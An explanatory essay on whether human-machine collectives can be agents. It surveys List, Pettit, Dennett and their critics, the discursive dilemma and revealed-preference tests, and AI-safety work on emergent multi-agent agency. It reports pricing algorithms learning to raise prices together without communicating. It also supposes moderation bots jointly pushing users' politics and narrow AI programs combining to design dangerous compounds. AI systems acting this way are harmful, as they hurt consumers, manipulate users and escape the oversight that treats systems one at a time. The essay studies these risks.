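# Measuring goal-directedness and capability in distributed human-machine collectives

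## What it means to ask whether a collective is an agent

A *collective* is a set of people, AI systems or both whose actions affect one another and jointly produce outcomes, such as the traders on a stock exchange and their trading programs. In a *human-machine collective*, both people and algorithms take part in deciding or acting. The study of collective agency concerns collectives whose outcomes look as if the group itself had aimed at them. Philosophers have long asked when a collective should be called an agent. More recently, computer scientists have tried to measure how agent-like a collective is and, separately, how much it can do.

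Suppose several shops sell the same heater, and each uses a program to set its price based on rivals' prices and its own sales. Over some months, every price climbs well above the competitive level, although no shopkeeper planned the rise and the programs exchanged no messages. Economists have shown that pricing algorithms can learn to do this from market signals alone, as Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues note in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025).

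Ranking systems can also change what people write. In 2018 Facebook rebuilt its News Feed ranking around "meaningful social interactions", and its internal scoring system gave one point for a like and 30 for a significant comment. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) draws on internal company documents to describe how publishers and political parties turned towards outrage in response. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had taken its posts from half negative to 80% negative. This is the party's own estimate, and a Facebook spokesman denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions. The evidence about what users see is firmer. Northwestern IPR's *Detox for Social Media* reports an experiment with 2,000 Bluesky users in which ranking by engagement amplified contentious posts.

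Research fields can also narrow, in the extreme case to a single topic. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers than those who did not, but the AI papers collectively covered 4.63% less topical ground than the others. It is hard to imagine that any of those scientists set out to narrow science. The contraction is small, and because the study compares two kinds of paper, it does not show that a field narrowed over time.

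People often talk about countries and companies as if they had goals, and they might say in the same way that a market wants high prices or a platform wants anger. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) defends this habit as an approximation that can help with prediction. But an unplanned pattern is not enough to justify it. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) calls behaviour emergent when it arises from the interaction of a system's parts and nobody could deduce it from the parts taken singly. A traffic jam fits that description but has no goal.

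### The basic terms

An *agent* is a system that has goals and acts to achieve them based on how it represents its surroundings. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit apply roughly this account to groups. A mouse looking for cheese is an agent in this sense, and Kenton, Kumar and colleagues use such a mouse in *Discovering Agents* (2022) to show how the other terms fit together.

A mouse stands on the middle square of three and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it intended with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The mouse's *goal*, the outcome it acts to bring about, is getting the cheese. A *utility function* is a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the system is assumed to prefer. Here it gives 1 for cheese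 and 0 for no cheese. A *policy*, such as "go right", is a rule that determines what a system does in each situation, or with what probability. A *causal model* describes which variables affect which, so it can be used to work out what would happen if someone changed one of them from outside. Here, the mouse's choice affects its position, and its position and the cheese's location together determine whether it eats.

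Consider a mouse that goes the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way, with cheese on the right nine times in ten. Choosing right yields cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left yields it with probability 0.30. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is on the left nine times in ten, the two probabilities swap. If the mouse learns of the change and starts choosing left, its earlier choice of right had something to do with cheese. If it keeps choosing right, it may simply turn right wherever the cheese is. Kenton and colleagues use this contrast to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. Their everyday example is a firm that sets a price to maximise profit and would set a different one if it knew that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

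*Goal-directedness* is how well an observer can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues some goal. A mouse that follows the cheese wherever the experimenter puts it is much more goal-directed than one that always turns right. *Capability* is how well a system performs a range of tasks it is given, whatever goals it tends to pursue. A mouse that can solve mazes still has that capability when it is asleep.

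Jørgensen and colleagues apply the predictive idea to groups. They define a *collective agent* as a collective whose joint behaviour can be predicted well by modelling it as a single agent. It need not have a leader (their examples include an improvising jazz ensemble and a school of fish avoiding a predator), and its members need not share an aim, since buyers and sellers do not. Much of the earlier philosophy included stricter conditions, such as that members hold one another's intentions in mind. The behavioural approach drops that condition, so it can be applied to a market of pricing programs. Jørgensen and colleagues do not claim that rational, goal-driven behaviour is all there is to agency.

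If a utility function assigns every outcome the same number, then anything a system does is optimal under it. Any stone then counts as an agent, and calling it one predicts nothing. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent "non-trivial" only if its behaviour differs between at least two settings of the surrounding circumstances, which excludes the stone. This requirement is still weak, and a claim that some market or platform has a goal should meet a much stricter one. We should be able to use the proposed goal to predict which changes in circumstances will alter the behaviour, and how.

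### What goal-directedness is not

A collective can have either goal-directedness or capability without the other. A volunteer search party with no map and one torch may find nobody, yet everything it does makes sense only as looking for the missing walker. An online marketplace for freelance work can deliver a translation, a tax return or a bridge design to whoever pays, but it doesn't favour any of these outcomes. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) makes this distinction by defining goal-directedness as the propensity to use whatever resources and capabilities one has towards a given goal. In its experiments, language models stack blocks into towers after taking noisy measurements of each block's height. A model that measures badly will not build the best tower, but it is still highly goal-directed if it does its best with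 the poor measurements.

Confusing goal-directedness with capability leads to mistakes in measurement. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a system that consistently fails may be unable to succeed, though a careless observer would infer that it wasn't trying. According to the paper, there is also no established method for reliably attributing goals to AI agents. Attributing them to collectives is unlikely to be easier. A committee that produces nothing may have no common aim, or it may have one but no working way of reaching a decision.

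Neither goal-directedness nor capability implies consciousness. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) describes "functional agency" as generating actions towards an objective, having some model of what those actions lead to, and adapting when the model changes. None of this requires the system to feel anything, so someone can believe that a company has goals without believing that it is conscious.

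Agency is also separate from legal personhood. A dormant shell company is a legal person but does nothing, and an informal price-fixing ring may act very consistently without any legal standing. Moral responsibility raises its own difficulties. Its nearest counterpart in the courts is legal liability. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) notes that liability often depends on whether some person failed to take reasonable care. It can be unclear who that person is even when a single AI agent causes the harm. If twenty systems were shown to behave as one agent, a court would still have to decide whom to hold liable.

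The distinction between a goal and a mere function is the hardest to apply in practice. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock reduces the flow of water as well as a valve could, but it would not adapt if someone widened the pipe. Many claims about markets similarly identify a function without showing a goal. A market may spread information about scarcity very efficiently, but that alone gives no reason to think it would reorganise itself to keep doing so.

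A thermostat is harder to classify. If an engineer swaps the heater for a cooler, the thermostat keeps switching as before and cools a room that is already too cold, so it is not an agent by the test of adaptation. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the swap, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat *together with the process that created it* is an agent. Whether a system counts as an agent therefore depends on where one draws its boundary, which is seldom obvious for collectives.

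### Whose goal it is

A goal that predicts what a collective does may still belong to somebody in particular. An *own goal* is one that predicts the collective's behaviour and is not simply the goal of a member, owner or designer.

Suppose the owner of a furniture firm wants cheap chairs. The firm makes them, and finds another supplier when timber runs short. When the owner later asks for expensive tables instead, the workshop retools. The goal of making cheap chairs predicted the firm's behavior well for years, but it was the owner's goal throughout, and the firm dropped it as soon as the owner did.

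In a second firm, the owner wants to stay small, the staff want shorter hours and the customers want chairs they can repair, yet output grows every year. The purchasing software orders timber on the assumption of growth, managers earn bonuses for beating last year's sales, and the firm can meet the terms of its bank loan only by expanding. Managers contract work out when the owner caps the size of the workshop, and the sales team finds new customers when existing ones complain and leave. Treating growth as the firm's goal predicts all of this, even though growth is not what the owner, the staff or the customers want.

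The managers' desire for bonuses may fully explain the firm's growth. Abolishing the bonus would test this. If growth stops, the firm's supposed goal was a by-product of the managers' goal. If growth continues by some other route, through the loan terms or the software, the case that the firm has its own goal becomes stronger. Drifting away from what everyone wants would not make that case unless the firm also acted to recover its course when something blocked it.

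This standard is modest. Miehling and colleagues distinguish autonomy in means, where a system finds its own way to an objective it was given, from autonomy in ends, where it generates the objective itself. The second firm never deliberated about growth or adopted it as a goal. It has a goal of its own only in the sense that it keeps correcting itself in a direction that no single party's wishes explain.

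### Four questions for any particular case

Anyone who wants to call a given market, platform or research field an agent has to answer four questions.

1. Where does the collective begin and end?
2. Does one stable goal predict its behaviour when circumstances change?
3. Whose goal is that?
4. What can the collective do, compared with a stated baseline?

Facebook's 2018 change shows that whether a collective looks like an agent can depend on where its boundary is drawn. If the system includes only the users, the publishers and the ranking formula, the formula resembles the thermostat, because it goes on rewarding comments whatever the comments do to people. If the system also includes the company's staff and executives, it does adapt. According to Hagey and Horwitz, data scientists warned of the side effects and proposed fixes, and the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, resisted some of the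 fixes for fear of reducing engagement. With this wider boundary, engagement predicts the platform's conduct better than anger does, because a company pursuing engagement would presumably have promoted calm posts if they had drawn more comments. The company had set this objective itself, so the platform's apparent goal of promoting anger was largely the company's goal of engagement, pursued through other people's posts.

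Attributing a goal to a collective must also let us predict its behavior under changed circumstances better than we could from its members alone. *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (2022) explains the content on a platform by each producer's pursuit of exposure. In its model, producers compete for a finite pool of attention by making whatever the algorithm ranks highly. If such a model predicts the next shift in posting as well as a "goal of the platform" would, the goal adds nothing. The same test applies to the heater market. If a new seller undercuts the rest, we should be able to predict whether prices return to their old level better by assuming a common goal than by knowing how each program learns.

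A *baseline* is the performance or prediction that a collective is compared against, such as the performance of its best member working alone. Without a baseline, a statement about capability means little. The choice of task also matters. Hao and colleagues report that AI use is associated with far more papers per scientist but a narrower range of topics across all papers, so the same community looks more capable by one measure and less capable by the other.

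### Why AI safety researchers ask

Developers have mostly trained and tested AI systems one at a time. In a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond and colleagues argue that this leaves a gap, and they list "emergent agency" among seven factors that can make groups of AI systems dangerous. They treat abilities and goals separately. A termite colony can build a mound that no single termite could, which is a matter of capability. Saying that the colony has the goal of building a mound is a further claim. It means that this goal predicts what the colony does, even though it would ​describe any one termite poorly.

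To illustrate collective abilities, they imagine three narrow programs, one that plans research, one that predicts the properties of molecules and one that synthesises chemicals. Together, these might design dangerous compounds far beyond the reach of each program alone. To illustrate collective goals, they imagine moderation bots on a social network, each programmed only to raise engagement or to filter unwelcome content, which together push users' political views in a consistent direction. The first example is more persuasive, because a steady push on opinion could be a side effect, like a traffic jam, unless the bots also found new ways to influence users when the old ones were blocked.

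Hammond and colleagues call the subject speculative. In early 2025 they knew of no example of collective agency among advanced AI agents, or of any example that posed an obvious risk, although simple construction robots modelled on termites had already built large structures without central control. Even so, they recommend that evaluations of dangerous abilities take account of the other systems a model will work with.

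Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind start from capability. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can perform any task humans can routinely perform. They think it may first appear as a "patchwork" spread over a network of agents, none of which is general, whereas most safety methods assume it will arrive as one system from one developer. In their example, one agent delegates the work of producing a financial report, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures from the filings, and a fourth writes code to analyse the trends. The first agent then assembles the report, which none of them could have produced alone. Agents might combine in this way inside something like a firm, or more loosely through a market, and a better program for distributing tasks could suddenly increase the network's abilities.

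The patchwork may also include people. Tomašev and colleagues concede that this could make the idea trivial, since a network that can call on human experts can do what humans do. They therefore look at who sets the objectives. If the AI agents set them and hire people only for narrow or physical jobs, the network still qualifies in a weaker sense.

Tomašev and colleagues propose recognising a patchwork AGI by watching for networks that routinely solve tasks no member can solve alone, over a wide enough range of cognitive work. This tests capability against a baseline, and the result depends heavily on the tools and time given to the lone member. It does not test for goals. They describe AGI of this sort as a "state of affairs" rather than an entity, and a network could pass their test while being no more inclined to any particular end than the freelance marketplace is. Such a network might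 still be dangerous because of what its users could ask of it, in which case the sensible precautions would concern access and oversight. A network that kept returning to an end nobody had given it would need different precautions, since screening its users would not change that end.

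## When philosophers count a group as an agent

Philosophers were asking whether a group could have aims of its own long before AI systems were networked, and they took their examples from courts, companies, churches and states. Christian List and Philip Pettit give one of the fullest answers in several papers and a book, *Group Agency* (2011). They begin with agents in general and then ask whether a group could be one. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) gives three conditions for being an agent. An agent has representational states, which encode how it takes things to be; motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be; and the ability to act on its surroundings to get what it wants, given what it believes. Someone who wants tea, believes there is some in the kitchen and goes there to get it meets all three.

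These conditions are functional, meaning that they concern what a state does, whatever it is made of. In a shop, the stock list functions as a belief about what is on the shelves. If the list shows no heaters left, the staff order more, even if the list is wrong and the shop doesn't need them. They do so whether or not anyone in the shop believes that the heaters have run out.

### A committee that contradicts itself

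A group that acts on its beliefs needs them to be reasonably consistent. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, showed how easily a group can form inconsistent beliefs even when each member's beliefs are consistent.

Suppose a library committee has three members and must decide whether to open on Sundays. They agree that the library should open if it can afford the staff (p) and enough readers would come (q), and should otherwise stay shut. They vote like this:

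| | p: we can afford it | q: enough readers would come | p and q | not (p and q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Ben | yes | no | no | yes |
| Carla | no | yes | no | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no | yes |

Each member's answers are consistent, but the majority's answers contradict each other. The committee holds that the library can afford to open, that readers would come, and that these are not both true. Legal scholars had already noticed this in courts with several judges. One majority may find that there was a valid contract and another that the defendant broke it, while only one judge finds the defendant liable. List and Pettit call the general problem the *discursive dilemma*, because it can come up wherever people vote on connected questions.

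The committee would reject Sunday opening if it voted only on that question, but would approve it if it voted only on p and q and deduced the answer from them. The second method, which List and Pettit call premise-driven, can lead a group to a decision that all its members oppose. In their example, three workers who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They will do it if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different one of these points, so each point passes by two votes to one. The company therefore gives up the pay rise, although every worker is against doing so.

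Majority voting is not the only method with this weakness. List and Pettit consider any rule that turns the members' judgments into a set of judgments for the group, and they ask it to meet three conditions:

- *Universal domain*: the rule works for every combination of views that the members could hold, provided each member's own views are rational.
- *Anonymity*: it makes no difference which member holds which views.
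- *Systematicity*: the group's answer to a question depends only on the members' answers to that question, and in the same way for every question.

They also want the group's judgments to be complete (for every proposition on the agenda, the group accepts either it or its negation), consistent, and deductively closed (the group accepts every proposition on the agenda that follows from what it has accepted). They prove that no rule can meet all these conditions if the agenda contains two independent propositions, their conjunction, and the negation of that conjunction.

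For a committee of three, the library vote is enough to prove it. Under anonymity and systematicity, the group's answer on a proposition depends only on how many members accept it, and the same number must give the same answer for every proposition. Two members accept p, two accept q, and two accept "not (p and q)", so the group must accept all three propositions or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, it has rejected "not (p and q)", so completeness requires it to accept "p and q". But "p and q" entails p, which the group has rejected.

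The theorem is related to voting cycles, in which majorities rank options in a circle. List and Pettit (2004) compare the two in a second paper, *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*. Later work, such as Dietrich and List's *Propositionwise judgment aggregation* (2009), studies which agendas cause the problem when the rule must meet weaker demands, for example that no one member is a dictator.

### How groups get out of it

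Real groups do reach consistent positions, so they must give up one of the conditions. Some rely on their members' views converging. Suppose an odd number of members can stand in a line so that, on every question, the yes votes are all at one end and the no votes at the other. The majority then always agrees with the person in the middle, so the group's positions are consistent because that person's are. Other groups give up anonymity by letting a chair or a board decide when votes conflict. List and Pettit think many corporations work this way, though shareholders could still revolt.

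A group can also leave some questions unanswered. With three questions to settle, it will never contradict itself if it endorses only what more than two-thirds of its members accept. On a committee of three, that means unanimity, and List and Pettit expect that most groups would get nothing done under such a strict rule. The premise-driven method instead gives up systematicity by treating some questions as prior to others, which works as long as the members agree on which questions come first.

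A group could avoid the problem by never voting on connected questions, but few groups with a purpose can do that for long. List and Pettit imagine a party whose members vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September they have to vote on whether to cut spending elsewhere, and their earlier decisions bear on the answer. If the party follows the majority again, it may make promises that it cannot all keep. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, argues that any group with avowed purposes will meet this dilemma and must resolve it by making its views rational as a whole. The group must therefore sometimes overrule its majority on a question.

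This is why List and Pettit deny that a group's attitudes are a simple function of its members' attitudes. In a second library committee, suppose Ada again says yes to both premises, while Ben and Carla think that readers would come but that the library can't afford it. The vote on Sunday opening is again one in favour and two against. But a majority now rejects p, the premise that the library can afford to open, so a premise-driven committee keeps the library shut. The first committee opened it, even though its members gave the same answers about Sunday opening.

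The members' votes on all the questions together still determine what each committee decides. Philosophers say that the group's attitudes *supervene* on the members' contributions, which means that the group's attitudes cannot differ unless the contributions differ. List calls this relation "holistic" because it holds for the whole set of attitudes but can fail for any single question.

The theorem shows that a group can commit itself to something none of its members favours, as the worker-owned company does. This is a more modest result than phrases like "a mind of its own" suggest. A clerk could apply the premise-driven rule with pencil and paper, and nobody would say the paper has a mind. A group could therefore have a goal of its own, but the theorem doesn't show that any group has one, and it concerns consistent opinions rather than the pursuit of goals.

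### Telling an agent from a pretender

Many things reliably produce a result without being agents. Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, gives the example of the sunflower, which turns to follow the sun. He contrasts it with a simple robot that sets fallen objects upright on a table. The robot has to detect whether an object is a bottle or a cup, how far away it is and which way it is lying, and then adjust its movements. Pettit calls this ability to pursue a purpose by different means in different circumstances *purposive flexibility*, and he requires it of group agents.

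Some successful cooperation fails the requirement. In Pettit's example, strangers on a beach see a child struggling in the water. None of them can or will attempt a rescue alone, but it is obvious to everyone that they could form a chain, so they form one and save the child. The strangers have acted together, but Pettit thinks nothing about the group itself determines what it would have done if the child had been on a crumbling cliff. We could only guess what plan such helpful people would come up with. A company or a church has standing procedures for making plans, so there is some fact about how it would respond to a new situation, at least within the range it is organised to handle. It would respond in much the same way after some of its staff had left.

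Many temporary teams of AI agents may not be group agents in Pettit's sense. The agents that Tomašev and colleagues describe put together a financial report that none of them could produce alone. To count as a group agent, the team would also need some lasting way of deciding what to do when the filings are missing or the client wants something different.

List excludes crowds for a related reason. Treating the pedestrians who happen to be on a street as one agent explains nothing about them. He also excludes strikers, and villagers who cooperate to provide a public good, because the individuals are still the agents in those cases. He and Pettit take much the same view of markets. When people talk about what "the market" demands, they are using shorthand for a pattern in what many people believe and do.

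Pettit adds the condition that people in a group agent must go along with it knowingly, though perhaps unwillingly. A worker who takes a job to avoid starvation still knows what the job contributes to and accepts that the managers may give orders. Pettit is willing to call a colony of bees or ants, which keeps itself going through changes in food supply and nesting sites, an "organic" agent, like a body made of cells. He does not think people could form a group agent that way, because they regard what they do as their own action, for which others can hold them responsible.

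The members also need a shared set of aims and beliefs to act on. Pettit borrows the simplest arrangement from the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes. The group appoints a spokesperson, who sets its aims and beliefs and tells the members what to do in its name. If a company's spokesperson announces that it will stop selling heaters, that becomes the company's intention because the members have agreed to act on what she says. A group without a spokesperson has to form its aims and beliefs from its members' contributions, and the discursive dilemma is one problem that can arise when it does so by voting.

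In *How to Tell if a Group Is an Agent*, Pettit distinguishes two kinds of evidence that a system is an agent. One comes from how it deals with its impersonal surroundings, as when a robot rights a bottle, and the other from how it deals with other agents. He holds that in practice only the second kind can establish that a group is an agent, because the group agents we recognise can all make contracts and commitments with others. A removal firm gives this kind of evidence when it promises to come on Friday and hires another van after its own breaks down.

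Someone measuring goal-directedness has reason not to make that the only test. It suits firms and states well, but it excludes any collective that pursues an end but cannot make promises. Pettit's condition of knowing participation raises a similar problem. He assumes that no mechanism could organise people into a group agent without their knowledge. Yet the ranking formula that Facebook introduced in 2018 changed what publishers posted, and few of them can have thought they were doing their part in a common enterprise. If such a platform turned out to pursue some end flexibly, Pettit's comparison with ants and bees might describe it better than his account of companies.

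### When being predictable is enough

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a much less demanding test. Taking the *intentional stance* towards something means predicting its behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. Dennett counts as an intentional system anything that is "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" (quoted in List). The stance works well for a chess player and often for a firm, but it is of little use for a volcano, whose behaviour is better explained by physical causes. Deborah Tollefsen has defended group agency along these lines. On such an *interpretivist* view, being an agent is just being successfully interpretable as one, so no further fact about the group's internal workings is needed. Several formal measures of goal-directedness express this idea mathematically.

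List disagrees about what successful prediction proves. For him, a group is an agent if it really has representational and motivational states and acts on them, and predictability is good evidence that it does. The difference rarely matters for an ordinary company, but it could matter for a shell company whose owner dictates its every move. An observer who knew nothing about the owner could predict the company quite well by treating it as an agent, but the beliefs and aims behind its conduct would all be the owner's.

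List uses prediction and explanation to argue that group agents are real. Economists explain what firms do by supposing that they maximise profit, and students of international relations have modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as two players in a game. If we cannot make sense of such bodies' behaviour without treating them as agents, List argues, we have a provisional reason to think that they are agents, just as physicists have a reason to believe in gravity because they cannot explain falling bodies without it. The argument depends heavily on group-level explanation being indispensable. Economists may treat firms as single agents because it is convenient and usually works, even though a patient study of the managers would explain the same decisions. Whether group-level explanation is indispensable is partly an empirical question, to be answered separately for each group.

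### The case for people only

In *Do corporations have minds of their own?*, Kirk Ludwig (2017) gives a deflationary account of how we talk about companies, one that doesn't require them to have minds of their own. Companies look like the best case for group agency because their staff can change completely while the company goes on pursuing the same policy. Ludwig's account relies on *status functions*, which a thing or person can perform only because people accept that it does. Banknotes and referees both have them. A *status role* is a status function that a person fills partly by acting intentionally in the role, as a finance director does. On this account, "the company bought a warehouse" is true because someone in the right role signed a contract and others accept that such a signature counts as the company's, so there need not be an additional mind that wanted a warehouse. When the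 finance director retires, the role continues because people continue to accept it.

In *How to Tell if a Group Is an Agent*, Pettit takes the opposite view. He holds that group agents are agents in their own right, not just fictions or fronts for individuals. The worker-owned company is probably his best case, since its policy is to give up the pay rise even though no worker holds that opinion. But a defender of Ludwig's approach can grant all of this. The workers accept a voting procedure, the procedure has a result, and "the company's judgment" is a name for that result. The discursive dilemma refutes the idea that one can infer a group's position from its members' opinions on the same question, but not the idea that the members' acceptance of a procedure explains the group's position. Pettit and Ludwig then disagree only about whether anyone gains by treating the results as the views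 of a single agent. An outsider who has to deal with the company next year, after its staff has changed, probably does gain by it.

Michael Bratman and Margaret Gilbert hold that whether people are acting together depends on what they have in mind. For Bratman, people share an intention when each intends that they do the thing together, each fits their own plans to the others', and all of this is common knowledge among them. Gilbert requires a joint commitment, which no party can cancel alone, so if two people are walking together and one strides off ahead without a word, the other is entitled to complain. Both accounts are attractive because they separate real cooperation from coincidence. People who run to the same shelter in a storm are not acting together if each is only trying to stay dry. If shops' pricing programs merely happened to raise prices in step, the shops would not be acting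 together either, however well a single goal predicted their prices.

Pettit answers that shared intention and group agency differ. The rescuers on the beach meet Bratman's conditions but are not a group agent, because they have no way to keep pursuing a purpose in new circumstances. Many employees of a large company work only for the wage. They know that their work helps the company pursue its ends, which is enough for Pettit, but they need not intend those ends themselves. We therefore cannot use Gilbert's and Bratman's conditions to determine which groups will pursue an end persistently. The conditions may be better for identifying who has agreed to what, which would matter to a court investigating price-fixing.

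Shared intention does help with a puzzle about how group agents begin. Pettit describes individuals turning themselves into a group agent by committing to reason collectively. Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, finds it hard to see how a collection of people could do that unless it was already an agent. A plausible reply is that the founders can do so by acting together once, as the rescuers did when they formed their chain. List allows that such joint action can be an ingredient of group agency, even though it isn't sufficient for it.

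The most recent criticism goes further and denies that group agents exist. In *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, Spiegel (2026) responds to the arguments of *Group Agency* one at a time, starting with the argument that we can often describe a group more simply by treating it as one agent. Spiegel agrees that we can, but says this shows only that the description is convenient. The laws of thermodynamics describe a gas far more simply than an account of every particle would, yet physicists can derive them from the statistics of the particles. Spiegel suggests that researchers using AI may one day be able to describe collective behaviour in terms of individuals in the same way, however long the description.

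The comparison with a gas supports List and Pettit at least as much as it supports Spiegel. Engineers can derive pressure from the motion of molecules and still regard it as a real property of the gas, which they can measure and use to predict when a boiler will burst. If groups relate to their members as gases relate to their molecules, it makes sense to ask which groups have a stable goal at the group level, as a gas has a pressure. Spiegel has a stronger case for insisting that the shorter description does not create a second kind of person.

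Spiegel also objects to how List and Pettit use the discursive dilemma. If a voting rule yields no consistent result, the natural conclusion is that the people have so far failed to form a common position, or that they should relax the rule. Concluding that the group must have a mind of its own assumes what was in question. List and Pettit often compare the relation between a group and its members to that between a mind and its neurons, and Spiegel answers that we have independent signs that minds exist but none that group minds do. This objection seems fair. But groups can still reach a consistent position despite the theorem, since *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* largely catalogues ways to relax the rule. Once a group has relaxed it, its position can differ from what its members think about the question. Spiegel and List and Pettit could agree about every vote and outcome and still disagree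 about what to call the result.

Their third dispute is about blame. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the courts held no individual responsible to a degree that seemed adequate. List reports this as a case for holding the company itself responsible. Spiegel's example is the roughly five-billion-dollar penalty that a US regulator imposed on Facebook over privacy violations. After such a fine, an employee who knew nothing may lose their job while the people who made the decisions escape punishment. Spiegel would rather assign responsibilities to named people in advance. The dispute doesn't help detect agency, whoever is right about punishment. List himself warns against inferring that something is fit to bear responsibility merely because we want something to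 blame.

Spiegel draws on the work of the psychologist Michael Tomasello instead of appealing to group agents. According to Tomasello, early humans had to hunt together or starve, so they developed the ability to form a common goal with a partner. Chimpanzees hunting monkeys also coordinate their positions, but each apparently wants to catch the prey for itself. Much later, as human groups grew, people learned to coordinate with strangers through shared conventions. Spiegel models the human case as a process that turns individual intentions into a synchronised one. This process requires at least that everyone involved wishes, openly or tacitly, to belong to the group. That requirement is hard to apply to human-machine collectives, because a pricing program or a ranking formula can alter the outcome as much as any member does, yet it is unclear what it would mean for one to wish to belong.

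### Groups as a kind of artificial intelligence

In a 2021 paper, List notes that companies and AI systems raise many of the same questions because both can pursue goals without being human. He suggests that a group agent is a special case of an artificial intelligence, one that runs on people following procedures instead of on circuits. Companies and AI systems both combine information from several sources, must revise their beliefs as new information arrives, and work badly if those beliefs conflict. List borrows the term "social software", which Rohit Parikh coined for voting systems and other social procedures that can be studied as computations.

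List also compares interpretability as an agent with Alan Turing's imitation game, a proposal to judge a machine's intelligence by whether an observer could tell its written answers from a person's. He expects anything that passes a suitable imitation game to be interpretable as an agent, and vice versa. But the two tests could give different results for groups. A company might pass the imitation game because its press office imitates a thoughtful person perfectly, yet not be interpretable as an agent because its departments work against one another.

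List acknowledges that the parallel between group agents and AI systems is incomplete. A group agent is made up of people, so its attitudes supervene on what they think and do, whereas people usually only cause an AI system to exist, by designing it and switching it on, and its later attitudes may not depend on anyone else's. He compares the designer to a parent, who helps shape a child but is not the agent of what the child does as an adult.

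A human-machine collective combines the two relations. A firm's purchasing committee might consist of two managers and a forecasting program with a vote. The discursive dilemma would arise as it does in the library, because the theorem applies to sets of judgments regardless of who or what holds them. But the committee's position would no longer depend only on human attitudes, so an explanation like Ludwig's or Spiegel's would have to treat the program as another participant or trace its votes back to the people who built it. List remarks that new technology may blur the boundaries between biological, electronic and social hardware, and this committee already combines two of these kinds.

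### What each view would have a measurer look for

Suppose we want to know whether the heater shops whose programs have raised prices together amount to an agent. A follower of Dennett would predict their prices in two ways, first by assuming the shops have a common goal and then by modeling each program. If assuming a common goal gives better predictions, and continues to do so as circumstances change, then on this view the shops are an agent and no further fact is needed to settle the question.

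List would accept the same forecasts as evidence, but he would also want to know what, if anything, represents the state of the market for the shops as a group, and what holds their common target. If each program tracks only its own sales and its rivals' prices, the shops may lack the states he requires, although a defender of the group's agency could answer that the programs hold those states between them. Pettit would want to know who can speak for the shops and whether anyone could make a deal with them. Shops linked only by a pattern of prices have no one to sign a contract for them as a group, but the same shops might easily qualify if they were organised as a trade association with officers and a bank account.

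Bratman and Gilbert would have the investigator read the shopkeepers' emails. Evidence that the owners had plans that fitted together, or that they complained to a shop that didn't go along with the others, would count for more than any pattern in the prices. Ludwig would have the investigator examine records of who holds which role and what the others accept as done in the group's name. Spiegel would have the investigator list what each owner intends and work out how those intentions combine. If that explains every price, and would also have predicted the response to a new seller, then on Spiegel's view the shops' "common goal" was only a shorter way of describing the owners' intentions.

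## Whether a group chooses as a single chooser would

Economists can test whether a buyer acts as a single agent using only a record of what the buyer chose and at what prices. The test rests on *revealed preference*, the idea that someone who buys one basket of goods when they could have afforded another likes the first at least as well. If these comparisons never form a cycle, one utility function can describe all the choices. The test doesn't depend on who made the choices, so it works for a couple or a committee as well as for one person.

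### Choices that run in a circle

Suppose Maya and Joe live together and spend £10 a month on rice and lentils.

| | Rice, per kg | Lentils, per kg | What they buy | Cost | Cost of the other month's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | £1 | £2 | 2 kg rice, 4 kg lentils | £10 | £8 |
| April | £2 | £1 | 4 kg rice, 2 kg lentils | £10 | £8 |

In March, Maya and Joe could have bought April's basket and had £2 left for more of both foods. They didn't, so any utility function that explains their choices must rank March's basket higher. By the same reasoning, their April purchases require it to rank April's basket higher, so no utility function fits both months. Yet if Maya, who loves lentils, shopped in March and Joe, who prefers rice, shopped in April, each of them chose sensibly.

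With more purchases, a contradiction can run through a chain of baskets. The *generalised axiom of revealed preference* (GARP), which Hubner (2026) sets out in *It's complicated*, rules this out. If a buyer chose basket A when B was affordable, and B when C was affordable, then A is revealed preferred to C, and the same holds for longer chains. The buyer satisfies GARP if they never choose the last basket in such a chain when the first would have cost them less.

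The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite list of purchases satisfies this axiom if and only if the buyer could have been maximising some utility function (setting aside functions under which more is no better). Nobody need have consulted such a function, since the theorem, like Dennett's intentional stance, concerns how an observer may describe the behaviour.

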